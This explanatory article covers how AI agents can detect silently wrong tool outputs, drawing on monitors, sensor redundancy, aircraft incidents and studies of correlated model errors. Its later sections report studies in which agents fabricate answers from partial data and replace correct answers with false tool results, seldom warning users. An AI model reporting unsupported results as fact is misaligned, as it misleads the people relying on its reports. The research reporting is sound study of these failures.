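These rules are much less well justified than a conservation law. One that fired in the experiments was a straight-line relation between the number of items in a shopping cart and its subtotal. Such a relation holds as long as every item has the same price. Like the ozone limit, it describes the data the program has received so far, and a correct output can break it.

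When an output breaks a rule, the monitor passes it on unchanged, with a note that names the broken rule and lists the tools that could do the same step. The agent can ignore the note.

On ToolMaze's own faults, the monitor flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct outputs. An earlier version, with rules taken only from the tools' published formats, had flagged 55% and 18%. But the benchmark's faults include negative prices and missing fields, which are the kind of faults such rules can express. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on agents that read electronics datasheets, acknowledges this problem. Its detector found every planted failure on all three models tested, which the paper attributes to the choice of faults, since they withheld the tools that the detector's rules looked for.

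Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore ran a fairer test. They based it on *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of 22 silent failures in one personal-assistant system over eight weeks. The new faults were written with access to Wu's categories and some sample outputs, but not the monitor's rules. Detection fell to 46.1% with one model and 45.3% with another. In the 46.1% run, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that violated a rule about structured values, such as data shifted into the wrong field. It caught only 6 of 27 that corrupted plausible text, and 4 of the remaining 19. With either model, it caught none of the eight truncation faults, as one would expect from the order list.

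Dip and colleagues applied the same kind of learned rules to an even harder case, wrong counts from a catalogue. The rules fired in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. A wrong count has the same type, sign and range as a right one, so the rules could not separate the two.

### Did the warnings help?

The main result of *Outcome Monitors* is that models completed more tasks with the monitor, though most runs still failed. Four models each attempted 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks, all with silent faults. They completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 (28.1%) with it. All four improved, as did a fifth model in a separate test, which went from 5 of 80 tasks to 20.

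The researchers also tested the monitor on customer-service tasks for an online shop. The rule closest to a flow balance was that the net payment for an order must equal the total of its items. When they broke this equality, one model completed 35 of 50 tasks both with and without the monitor. With the monitor, it completed nine tasks it had otherwise failed and failed nine it had otherwise completed. A second model did slightly better with the monitor, but the difference could easily be chance. When the fault was an impossible order status instead, the first model completed 6 tasks without the monitor and 20 with it.

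The experiment showed no benefit from the warning. It doesn't show that conservation rules fail to detect faults, because the researchers chose a fault that their rule could express. Since 70% of the tasks succeeded despite the broken payment figure, many of them probably didn't depend on it, which left little for the warning to improve. With only 50 tasks, the experiment could also have missed an improvement of up to about 23 percentage points.

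A further experiment suggests that the rise to 28.1% came at least partly from the list of alternative tools included in each warning. Two models received a general caution with every tool output, right or wrong. They completed 43 of 114 runs when the caution included the list, 30 when it didn't, and 29 with no caution. In another comparison, the researchers delayed each warning, including the list, until the next output that passed the checks. The agents completed 32 runs, compared with 33 when the warning came with the suspect output.

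So the agents seem to have benefited mainly from learning which other tools could do the job, information that no tool description included. The rules did limit warnings to between 80 and 91 per model, instead of about 600. Still, the improvement is better evidence for telling agents about alternative tools than for using learned rules to find faults.

Task completion rates also do not reflect all of the damage. In the test based on Wu's incidents, the monitor did not change the number of completed tasks. But among runs without the monitor in which the researchers could trace a corrupted value, the value reached a later tool call or the final answer in about one in five, and most of those runs still counted as successes.

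### What one warning is worth

The usefulness of a warning depends on how common faults are. Suppose that 1% of tool outputs are silently wrong, and that a monitor flags 46% of those and 1.39% of correct outputs. For 10,000 outputs, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 46 | 54 | 100 |
| Correct | 138 | 9,762 | 9,900 |
| Total | 184 | 9,816 | 10,000 |

Only 46 of the 184 warnings, or one in four, are correct. An output without a warning is still wrong 0.55% of the time, compared with 1% before the check.

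This calculation is only illustrative, because the 46% and the 1.39% come from different samples, the 1% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to all three. If one output in a thousand is wrong, about one warning in thirty is real. Warnings are right more often than wrong only when faults exceed about 3% of outputs. Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran their method on recorded responses from 427 real tools, where it flagged 0.80%. Even if all of those were false alarms, using 0.80% instead of 1.39% in the calculation would make more than one warning in three real.

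This is much less of a problem for a flow balance. With working meters, a residual as large as the −9 in the pipe example occurs about once in five million checks, so an alarm at that level is credible even when faults are rare. A warning that is right one time in four may still justify repeating a quick lookup, but it is a poor reason to cancel an order.

### What a model already knows

When there is no rule to check a tool output against, a language model can sometimes use its general knowledge instead. For example, it can use arithmetic to catch a broken calculator's mistake, but it can't use general knowledge to check how many units are on a particular shelf today.

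Bayes' rule shows what is missing. If $x$ is the value that the tool returns, then

$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid x)}{P(\text{no fault} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{fault})}{P(x \mid \text{no fault})}$$

A value returned by a tool is evidence of a fault only if faulty tools return it more often than working ones do. A stale cache and a fresh one return numbers like 47 about equally often, so seeing 47 barely changes the probability that the cache is stale.

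A surprising value isn't necessarily evidence of a fault. Suppose a stock lookup for a small shop returns 900, far more than such a shop usually holds. Perhaps one correct lookup in a thousand returns a number like that, after a bulk delivery, and so does one faulty lookup in a thousand. The ratio of those two rates is 1, so seeing 900 doesn't make a fault any more likely. The model can recognize that 900 is unusual, but judging whether it is wrong requires information about how often this shop takes bulk deliveries and how this lookup tends to fail.

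A conservation law avoids the difficulty, because it compares readings with each other and not with what is normal.

Experiments by Li and colleagues show roughly where the limits of models' general knowledge lie. One service didn't document its language codes, yet every model correctly used "en" for English, because the codes are a public standard. The department names that the models never guessed were one company's private choice. What a shop has on its shelves is private in the same way, and it also changes from day to day.

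News is another kind of fact that a model can't have learned in training. In one incident Wu describes, a logging bug put an error page into a cache, and a model turned it into a confident report of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report was false, but such a crisis was possible. People caught about 70% of the failures in Wu's study by reading the system's output, while the automated tests kept passing during most of them.

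Dip and colleagues tested this more directly, with counts from a made-up catalogue that no model could have seen in training. Agents with no protection gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with a fault. When a second model judged each result and the harness blocked whatever it rejected, 70.8% were still wrong. Wrong answers fell to 6.1% when the same judge also saw the extra counts from the identity, although the agent gave no count at all in most of these runs.

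## When a second source exists and fails independently

In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, the extra counts that helped the judge came from the same service as the count under test. They helped because an identity linked them to that count. Where no identity applies, an agent needs another reading of the same quantity from a source that doesn't fail at the same time and for the same reason.

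Engineers get a second source by fitting more sensors. This is easy with a thermometer, but aircraft sensors are expensive to duplicate and sometimes fail together. An agent can easily get a second answer to most questions, although some data has only one source, such as a shop's stock ledger. It is harder to get a second answer whose errors differ from those of the first.

### What a third sensor adds

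Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), by the avionics engineer Peter Lemme, distinguishes redundancy for detecting a failure from redundancy for operating through one. Two sensors are enough for detection, because a disagreement between them reveals the failure and the system can then switch off whatever depends on them. But the disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so a system that has to keep working needs a third to identify the faulty one.

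Suppose that each of three sensors is wrong 1% of the time and that they fail independently. A two-out-of-three vote fails when at least two of them are wrong, which has the probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03%. This is slightly pessimistic. If one sensor reads too high and another too low, a system that takes the middle value still gets the right answer.

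Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three sensors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Each sensor is still wrong 1% of the time, but that 1% is now made up of 0.9% independent failures and 0.1% shared ones. Independent failures make the vote wrong about 0.02% of the time and shared failures 0.1% of the time, for a total of 0.12%. That is about four times the error rate of the vote when all failures were independent.

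| Sensors in the vote | Wrong result if all failures are independent | Wrong result if one failure in ten hits every sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

If the sensors fail independently, going from three to five cuts the error rate by a factor of thirty. With the shared cause of failure, the two extra sensors make hardly any difference, and no number of sensors will bring the rate below 0.1%.

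Sensors that fail from the same cause can still disagree. In one case the Australian Transport Safety Bureau examined, blocked drain holes let water build up in an aircraft's airspeed probes, and all three systems gave wrong speeds at various times during take-off and climb. The pilots didn't notice, but the aircraft's computers detected the disagreement and raised an alert. A vote among sensors is much less reliable when the wrong readings match.

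### Perpignan, 2008

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, for a check flight at the end of its lease. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the French accident investigator BEA, records that two angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight, and that all seven people on board died when the aircraft crashed into the sea. An angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane on the fuselage that lines up with the airflow to measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If that angle gets too large, the wings stall, so the A320's computers limit it automatically.

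*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the findings of the BEA's final report. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at cruising altitude. Within about two minutes, both had stuck, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These values were normal for cruising flight and nearly matched, so the monitoring system gave no warning.

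About forty minutes later, the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to check that the automatic limit worked. Sensors 1 and 2 still read about 4 degrees, and the limit never activated. The crew waited for it until the speed had dropped to 99 knots and the stall warning sounded, 62 seconds before the recordings ended. According to Flight Safety Foundation, this warning came from sensor 3. BEA concluded from the angle at which it sounded that sensor 3 was working at that moment.

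The protection therefore failed even though one sensor had the right value. BFU (2015), the German accident investigator's interim report on a later incident, explains how computers in this family of aircraft combine the three sensors. They compare each value with the mean of all three and reject any sensor whose value is too far from it. They then use only sensors 1 and 2 for the calculations that follow, unless they have rejected one of those two. Under that rule, sensor 3 could not have triggered the protection at Perpignan, whether or not the computers had rejected it.

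Comparing each reading with the mean also makes the correct sensor look like the faulty one. If two frozen sensors read 4 degrees and the third correctly reads 10, the mean is 6. The correct reading is 4 degrees from the mean and the frozen ones are only 2 degrees away, so the correct sensor always crosses the threshold first.

This happened on the flight that BFU investigated, an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. Sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb. The permitted angle falls as the aircraft speeds up. When it had dropped to 4.2 degrees, the computers reacted to a stall risk that didn't exist and pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the protection took over, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only working one.

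The aircraft's fault message also named sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary, and the crew did so, but this had no effect. The technicians then looked at the actual readings and replied that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. After the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, the aircraft handled normally again and landed safely.

At Perpignan, a different kind of comparison did detect the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another estimated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. With the sensors frozen, the two estimates diverged, and a display showed the crew a message to check the weight, but they didn't notice it. This check was a form of analytical redundancy, and it worked because ice in a vane doesn't affect a fuel calculation.

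The frozen sensors were only part of the cause of the accident. BEA's statement of causes, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, attributes much of the accident to the crew's decision to improvise the check at a low height and their failure to stop it at the speeds in their own programme. Airbus's manual specified 14,000 feet for this check, and the crew did it at about 3,000. But they were also relying on a system that used three sensors, and a single careless rinse had disabled two of them.

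Engineers had known for years that several sensors could go wrong together. Bureau Veritas' *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991), a mandatory instruction for early A320s, dealt with a test command that could drive two sensors to a high angle at the same time. It required disconnecting two wires. For blocked sensors, American regulators ordered upgraded flight-computer software, which the U.S. Department of Transportation describes as better at detecting blockages, including several at once.

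Each extra sensor also costs money to buy and maintain, adds weight and takes up space, which is one reason engineers turn to analytical redundancy. Designers have disagreed about how many are worth having. Satcom Guru counts four angle-of-attack vanes on the BAC 1-11, an early British jet, and one on the first Boeing 737s. Lemme thinks that better tests of each sensor by itself would do more for the 737 than a third sensor. Before the Lion Air crash of 2018, one sensor on the 737 MAX had a large constant error. The angle of the airflow is predictable during the take-off run, while the aircraft is still on its wheels, and the computers could have used that invariant to catch the error without a second sensor.

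### Calling the same tool again

What counts as a second sensor for an agent depends on the information it needs. Suppose the purchasing agent is deciding how many umbrellas to order. It might need average weekly sales over the past year, a calculation that a program can redo, and the date of a national holiday, a public fact that hundreds of web pages give. It might ask another model whether the supplier's contract allows returns, and any number of other models can read the same contract. It might also need the number of umbrellas in stock, a unique record held in only one ledger.

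The easiest check in all four cases is to call the same tool again. This works well against transient faults, such as a reply garbled while the server was overloaded. If 1% of calls fail this way, independently of each other, both calls in a pair will be wrong about once in 10,000 pairs.

A persistent fault gives the same wrong answer every time. As long as the stale cache holds 47, the lookup will return 47, so agreement between two calls is no evidence of what is on the shelf. If a single call is wrong 1% of the time, and half of those errors come from persistent faults and half from transient ones, two matching answers are still wrong about 0.5% of the time. A third or a tenth call won't improve on that, for the same reason that a fifth sensor didn't help much against a shared cause.

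Also, repeating a call is safe only if the tool reads data without changing anything. If the agent isn't sure its umbrella order went through and calls the ordering tool again, it may end up with twice as many umbrellas.

Engineers can recognize a stuck sensor from its history. The BFU collected airlines' analyses that searched recorded flights for sensors that stayed at an inappropriate constant value. On the flight from Bilbao, the two readings stayed frozen for about an hour and a half, which is hardly plausible for an aircraft that is climbing, turning and descending.

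Calling a tool several times within a minute doesn't give an agent such a history. Suppose customers buy umbrellas at random, at an average of five an hour. Two correct lookups a minute apart will give the same number 92% of the time, because usually nobody has bought one in between. If the lookups are an hour apart, the chance of no sale is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, so an unchanged count would be good evidence of a stale cache. But the agent may finish its task in a minute. To use this check, the shop would have to store the results of earlier lookups and compare them across tasks.

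### Redoing a calculation

Running a program a second time repeats any bug in it, so N-version programming uses separately written programs instead. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system takes the majority result. The expected benefit comes from the voting arithmetic above, so it depends on the programs failing independently.

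Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test inputs. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that reliability calculations for multi-version programming must include dependent errors, not that the method was worthless.

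Repeating this with human programmers would be slow and expensive, but it is now fairly easy with coding agents. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) did so in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the original specification, which describes how to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases and were then run on a million random inputs.

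To find out how many shared failures to expect, Ron and colleagues took each program's own failure rate and calculated the probability that two or more would fail on the same input by chance:

$$P(\text{two or more fail}) = 1 - P(\text{none fail}) - P(\text{exactly one fails})$$

Over a million inputs, this predicts about 115 shared failures. The programs produced 429.

Many of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 2, because it only has to span the two outer points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which has a radius of 2.5. If the permitted radius is 2.2, those programs wrongly report that the points don't fit. Different agents made this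 mistake in Pascal, Python and Rust, so using different languages didn't prevent it.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

The drop in the mean is less impressive than it looks, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average for the remaining 47 programs is about 173. Voting is very good at cancelling one bad program, but much less effective against a mistake that many programs share. The groups that failed at all failed about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times. So most groups either got everything right or failed on every input the shared mistake affects, depending on whether at least two of their three members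 had made it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger study with more varied tasks, using twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. A single program passed every test for its problem in 88% of cases, and a vote among five programs did so in 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given, and below 30% when all five programs came from the same model. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

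For the purchasing agent, this makes a second calculation of average weekly sales worthwhile. It takes little extra work and will catch an error that only one program makes, but it won't catch an error in their shared input. If the sales table is missing its last two rows, both programs will return the same wrong average. Ron and colleagues point out that they tested faults in the programs, not network failures or crashes of external tools.

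### Web pages that copy each other

Websites that copy a fact from the same source don't fail independently, so even public facts, which seem to have the most redundancy, may have little. If eight out of ten websites copied the date of a holiday from one online calendar, those eight amount to a single sensor. When the calendar is wrong, a majority vote among the ten sites will pick the wrong date.

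Truth discovery is the problem of determining which of several conflicting sources is right when the correct answers are unknown. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reviews the classical methods, which estimate the true answers by a weighted vote, give more weight to the sources that agreed with the result, and repeat. This is reasonable if the sources err independently, but if many of them copy, the method gives the copiers more weight for agreeing with each other.

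To detect copying, Dong and colleagues, whose work Berti-Equille summarizes, looked for false values that two sources share. The reason for using false values is that there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. Suppose that two websites are each wrong about 20% of facts, and that every fact has ten equally likely wrong values. If the sites work independently, they will give the same wrong value for

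$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.4\%$$

of facts. If one simply copies the other, they will do so for 20% of facts, which is fifty times as often. Shared correct values are much weaker evidence. Independent sites are both right 64% of the time, and a site and its copy 80% of the time, a ratio of only 1.25. Five shared errors therefore multiply the odds of copying by about 300 million, and five shared correct answers multiply them by about three.

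But the method has to identify which values are false, and it does this using its current estimate of the truth. In the holiday example, the eight copies determine that estimate. Their wrong date counts as correct, so they appear to share no errors, and the two correct sites appear wrong. Berti-Equille calls the measure circular in this situation, which is also when it is most needed.

A long record of other facts could reveal which pages copied, if the copiers were in the minority on some of those facts. An agent that reads ten pages once to answer one question doesn't have such a record, which is the same difficulty as with the stale cache. It would usually do better to look for where the pages got their information and count each origin once. For a national holiday, it can more simply check the website of the government that sets the date. One official page is better evidence than any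 number of calendars, although the agent then depends on a single source again.

### Asking other models

If the agent asks a second model whether the supplier's contract allows returns, it gets an answer from a system that another company may have built and trained. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how independent different models' errors are, using multiple-choice questions and more than 350 models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On one set of questions, with three wrong options each, picking at random would give 33% agreement, but the average was 60%. On another set, where most questions had more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for picking at random.

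Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A more accurate model is therefore less useful as a second opinion than its accuracy suggests, because it makes fewer mistakes but a larger share of them will match the first model's.

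The random baseline exaggerates the problem a little. Question writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, so even two people answering independently would pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time when both were wrong. This matters for explaining why models make the same mistakes, but not for a vote, because a wrong answer that attracts most of the voters wins regardless of why it is tempting.

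Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a formula that turns such correlations into a number of voters. If $N$ models have errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten copies of one model, the measured correlation of 0.70 gives an effective number of 1.4. As $N$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so even a thousand copies would count as about 1.4. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2. These were small models from 2024, and the exact values may well differ for newer ones. But the formula puts a ceiling on the benefit of extra voters for any correlation above zero.

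*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen newer models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all fifteen got only 84.3% right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

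The majority vote beat eleven of the fifteen models and did much better than their average of about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The vote lost to the best model partly because the pool included some weak models, whose votes counted equally. The harm from correlated errors is clearer when the vote is compared with the accuracy of about 98% that a majority would have reached if models with these accuracies had erred independently.

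One possible fix is to give less weight to models that tend to agree. Berti-Equille tried this with thirteen agents built on five base models, counting agents that shared a base model as about one vote in total. On a general-knowledge test of 10,000 questions, accuracy rose from 67.4% with a simple majority to 70.7%. But the largest group of related agents in this pool was also the least accurate, so reducing its influence was bound to help. In pools where the largest group was the most accurate, the same correction made the results worse. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without using some of the correct answers.

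Choosing the single best agent using twenty questions with known answers was more accurate than every voting method on three of the four tests. A company that wants to know whether its agent reads contracts correctly would probably learn more by having a person check twenty contracts than by adding ten more models to the vote.

### One company's ledger

A vote among models can't supply information that none of them has. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test were about a government resolution whose text was not in the prompt. All fifteen models got one of these questions wrong, and fourteen got the other wrong. A vote on the stock count would always have this problem, because no model has access to the shelf.

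Copies of the count, such as the one in last night's backup, all come from the same ledger, so they are no more independent than the eight holiday calendars. Comparing them can reveal a stale copy if the agent can read one without going through the cache, but it can't reveal a mistake in the ledger itself.

More independent evidence comes from records that other people keep for their own purposes. The supplier has a delivery note for every box of umbrellas, and the card company records every card payment. With these, the agent could repeat the earlier balance of opening stock, deliveries and sales using figures from three organizations instead of one. The records have gaps, since the card company has no record of cash sales and a delivery note shows what the supplier packed, not what arrived. They can also share an error with the shop's own records. If the shop ordered under the wrong product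 code, its ledger and the supplier's note will both contain that code.

Language models have made some kinds of redundancy very easy. An agent can rerun a query, have three programs written for one calculation, or get ten opinions on a contract. Each of these removes some errors, though fewer than independent checks would, and all of them work on information the agent already has. A second observation of the shelf still takes about as much work as it always did, because somebody has to walk over and count the umbrellas, or the shop has to install a scale or a scanner, which is hardware redundancy again. Few shops would pay for a second observation before every order, but it may be worth it before a large one.

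## How an agent reads a plausible wrong result

The tank controller only compares a reading with 80. An engineer decided in advance that a reading of 60 means the tank is 60% full. An agent receives text and has to work out what it means before acting. If a tool returns sales figures that add up to 32,000, the agent must decide whether these are dollars or units, a month's sales or a year's, and all of the sales or only some. So even a correct output can lead to a wrong belief. A tool output can also contain instructions, which a sensor reading cannot.

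### From tool output to premise

In one of Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to report total revenue, which was $48,750. The tool that read the data returned only half of the rows, without an error message, and those rows added up to $32,000.

The harness puts the rows in the agent's context, where they look like any complete list. The agent has no earlier estimate of this revenue to compare them with, so it finds no conflict. It adds the rows up correctly and reports "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The tool's output didn't state that these were all the rows, so the incomplete data became a false statement only when the agent added that claim.

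Suppose the agent must next work out a 10% commission. It uses its own total and gets $3,200 instead of $4,875. The context now contains both the tool's rows and the agent's statement of their total. Both come from the same truncated read, though they look like two sources that agree. An explicit belief state could record that the total depends on a single unchecked reading, but the basic agent loop keeps only the text.

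A tool output can also attach a correct number to the wrong item. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) describes an agent that looks for the store with the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the altered tool output assigns that amount to Store A. A range limit would not catch the error, because $450,000 is a real figure from the table. Across 118 data-analysis tasks, alterations of this general kind lowered the success rate of agents built on a GPT model by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent software.

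### How much weight a result gets

When a tool output contradicts something the model believes, the model has to weigh one against the other. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, describe this with log-odds, which turn a probability $p$ into $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Let $\eta$ be the model's log-odds for the right answer before it sees the tool output, and $\nu$ the log-odds that the output supports. The revised log-odds are then

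$$\rho = \eta + \lambda(\nu - \eta)$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the authority that the model gives to the tool.

Suppose a model is 90% sure of the right answer, and a misleading search result gives that answer only a 20% chance. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the model ends up 60% sure and keeps its answer. With $\lambda = 0.8$, it ends up 34% sure and probably switches. Its confidence falls below 50% when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.61.

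Zhao and colleagues prove that, under their measure of error, the best $\lambda$ is zero whenever the model's own log-odds are at least as high as the tool's average. In records from one model, tool use turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.2% of the cases that met this condition and in 0.5% of the others. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a model can lose only a right answer it already has, but shuffling the changes at random among the questions reproduced less than half of the effect. The rule is hard to apply because it depends on the model's confidence in the right answer, which can't be measured without knowing which answer is right.

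It also doesn't protect against a wrong revenue total or stock count, because the model has almost no prior belief about either and ends up with the tool's value for any $\lambda$ above zero.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested questions where the model did have an answer of its own to weigh against the tool's. They first asked 14 models each question without tools, then gave them false tool outputs and counted how often the models replaced a correct answer with the false one. On average, this happened in 56.4% of cases with web search, 33.5% with a tool that runs code for arithmetic, and 26.8% with summaries from another language model. For example, all 14 models correctly answered without tools that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading altered search results.

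Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the final answer repeated the code tool's wrong number. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs for one model and 96% for the other, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user.

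On arithmetic tasks, six models adopted a wrong result in 40.2% of runs when it came from the code tool, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The models also had different tools available in the two set-ups, so trust doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Ignoring a correct result

An agent that trusted its tools less would more often make the opposite mistake of ignoring a correct result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured this mistake with 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that required a tool. In each task, the tool returned a value that differed from the one a model had probably memorized, such as a new share price. The benchmark treats the tool's value as correct, so a model fails if it calls the tool and then leaves the returned value out of its answer.

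Of the 19 models in the main comparison, 17 did this in less than 6% of tasks. The other two, both older Llama models, did it in 11.2% and 30.4%. A more common failure, and one a thermostat cannot make, was not calling the tool at all. Even the best model, Grok-4.3, skipped the call in 11.8% of tasks.

The typical model ignored 12.2% of tool results in finance, the worst subject, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity, as measured by a simple automatic rule. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and market values compete with the tool's figures. The rule counts some faithful paraphrases as failures, so the finance figure may be too high.

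Three models took part in both this test and the one by Yang and colleagues:

| Model | Ignored a correct result that contradicted memory | Adopted a false but plausible search result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.3% | 61.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.7% | 66.0% |

The tasks differ, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but they fit a general habit of deferring to tools. A model that always deferred would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. In both tests, the model sees a value that disagrees with its memory. To do well on both, it has to judge whether the fact is likely to have changed, which is true of a share price but not of the first animal in orbit. Models did this a little in the search test, where they adopted false values more often for facts that change quickly. But even for facts that never change, false results replaced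 more than half of their previously correct answers.

### Nine faults on a real file system

Kaynar and colleagues studied what agents do after a tool fails. The agents used real files, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The researchers wrote 30 tasks, which required a minimum of two to seven tool calls depending on the task, and gave each one an alternative route to the answer. In each test run, they caused one of nine faults at a chosen call. Some faults were genuine. For instance, the operating system refused access to a file after the researchers removed its permissions.

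Four models attempted each task three times under every fault that applied to it, for 2,100 runs. Another model compared the final answers with the known correct answers. It counted an answer as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported result, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Fault | Does a retry work? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
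|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Never | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Never | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Never | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Never | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | Never | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
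| Not found | Never | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Denied permission was by far the hardest fault to recover from, but agents usually admitted that they had failed. Partial data was easier to recover from but much more dangerous, because 63% of the runs without a correct answer ended in fabrication, compared with 16% when the system denied permission.

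The 38.3% probably understates the effect. The partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example because the tool was returning a single row anyway. If all the fabrications came from the runs with damaged data, the fabrication rate in those runs was about 56%.

A further experiment changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tasks and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. This is good evidence that the content of the reply causes much of the fabrication.

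Fabrication rates also varied by model, from 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Haiku answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% against 67.6%), but when it failed, it fabricated about half the time, compared with a sixth for DeepSeek. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. This holds in their data, but the type of fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%.

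### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less often after many failed attempts, even though they were then closer to running out of steps. For faults that never clear, they counted how often the agent repeated a call that had visibly failed. Agents that repeated it at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, while those that repeated it three or more times fabricated in 7.0% and failed honestly in 82.2%.

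This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail. All runs with partial data therefore fall into the group with few retries, and these runs have the most fabrication. To address this, the researchers analyzed partial and malformed data separately and counted any repeat of the affected call. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

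They call the underlying mechanism silent ingestion. The agent immediately accepts the faulty data, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on it. The retry counts fit this account but don't prove it. The fault damaged the data on every call, so an agent that noticed missing rows might sensibly have tried a different tool instead of retrying.

The effect of written reasoning is stronger evidence. When agents acted without first writing down their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% for partial data. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so the extra fabrications replaced honest reports of failure. Writing out their reasoning let the agents notice that a result looked incomplete, but they then mostly reported the problem instead of finding the right answer. Kraishan, however, found that models trained to reason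 at length noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts. Both results may hold, because the first study compared the same models with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared models with different training.

Telling agents to report missing data and never make up a value cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. This helped mainly when the tool had returned an explicit error. When the tool returned only partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, presumably because the agents didn't know anything was missing.

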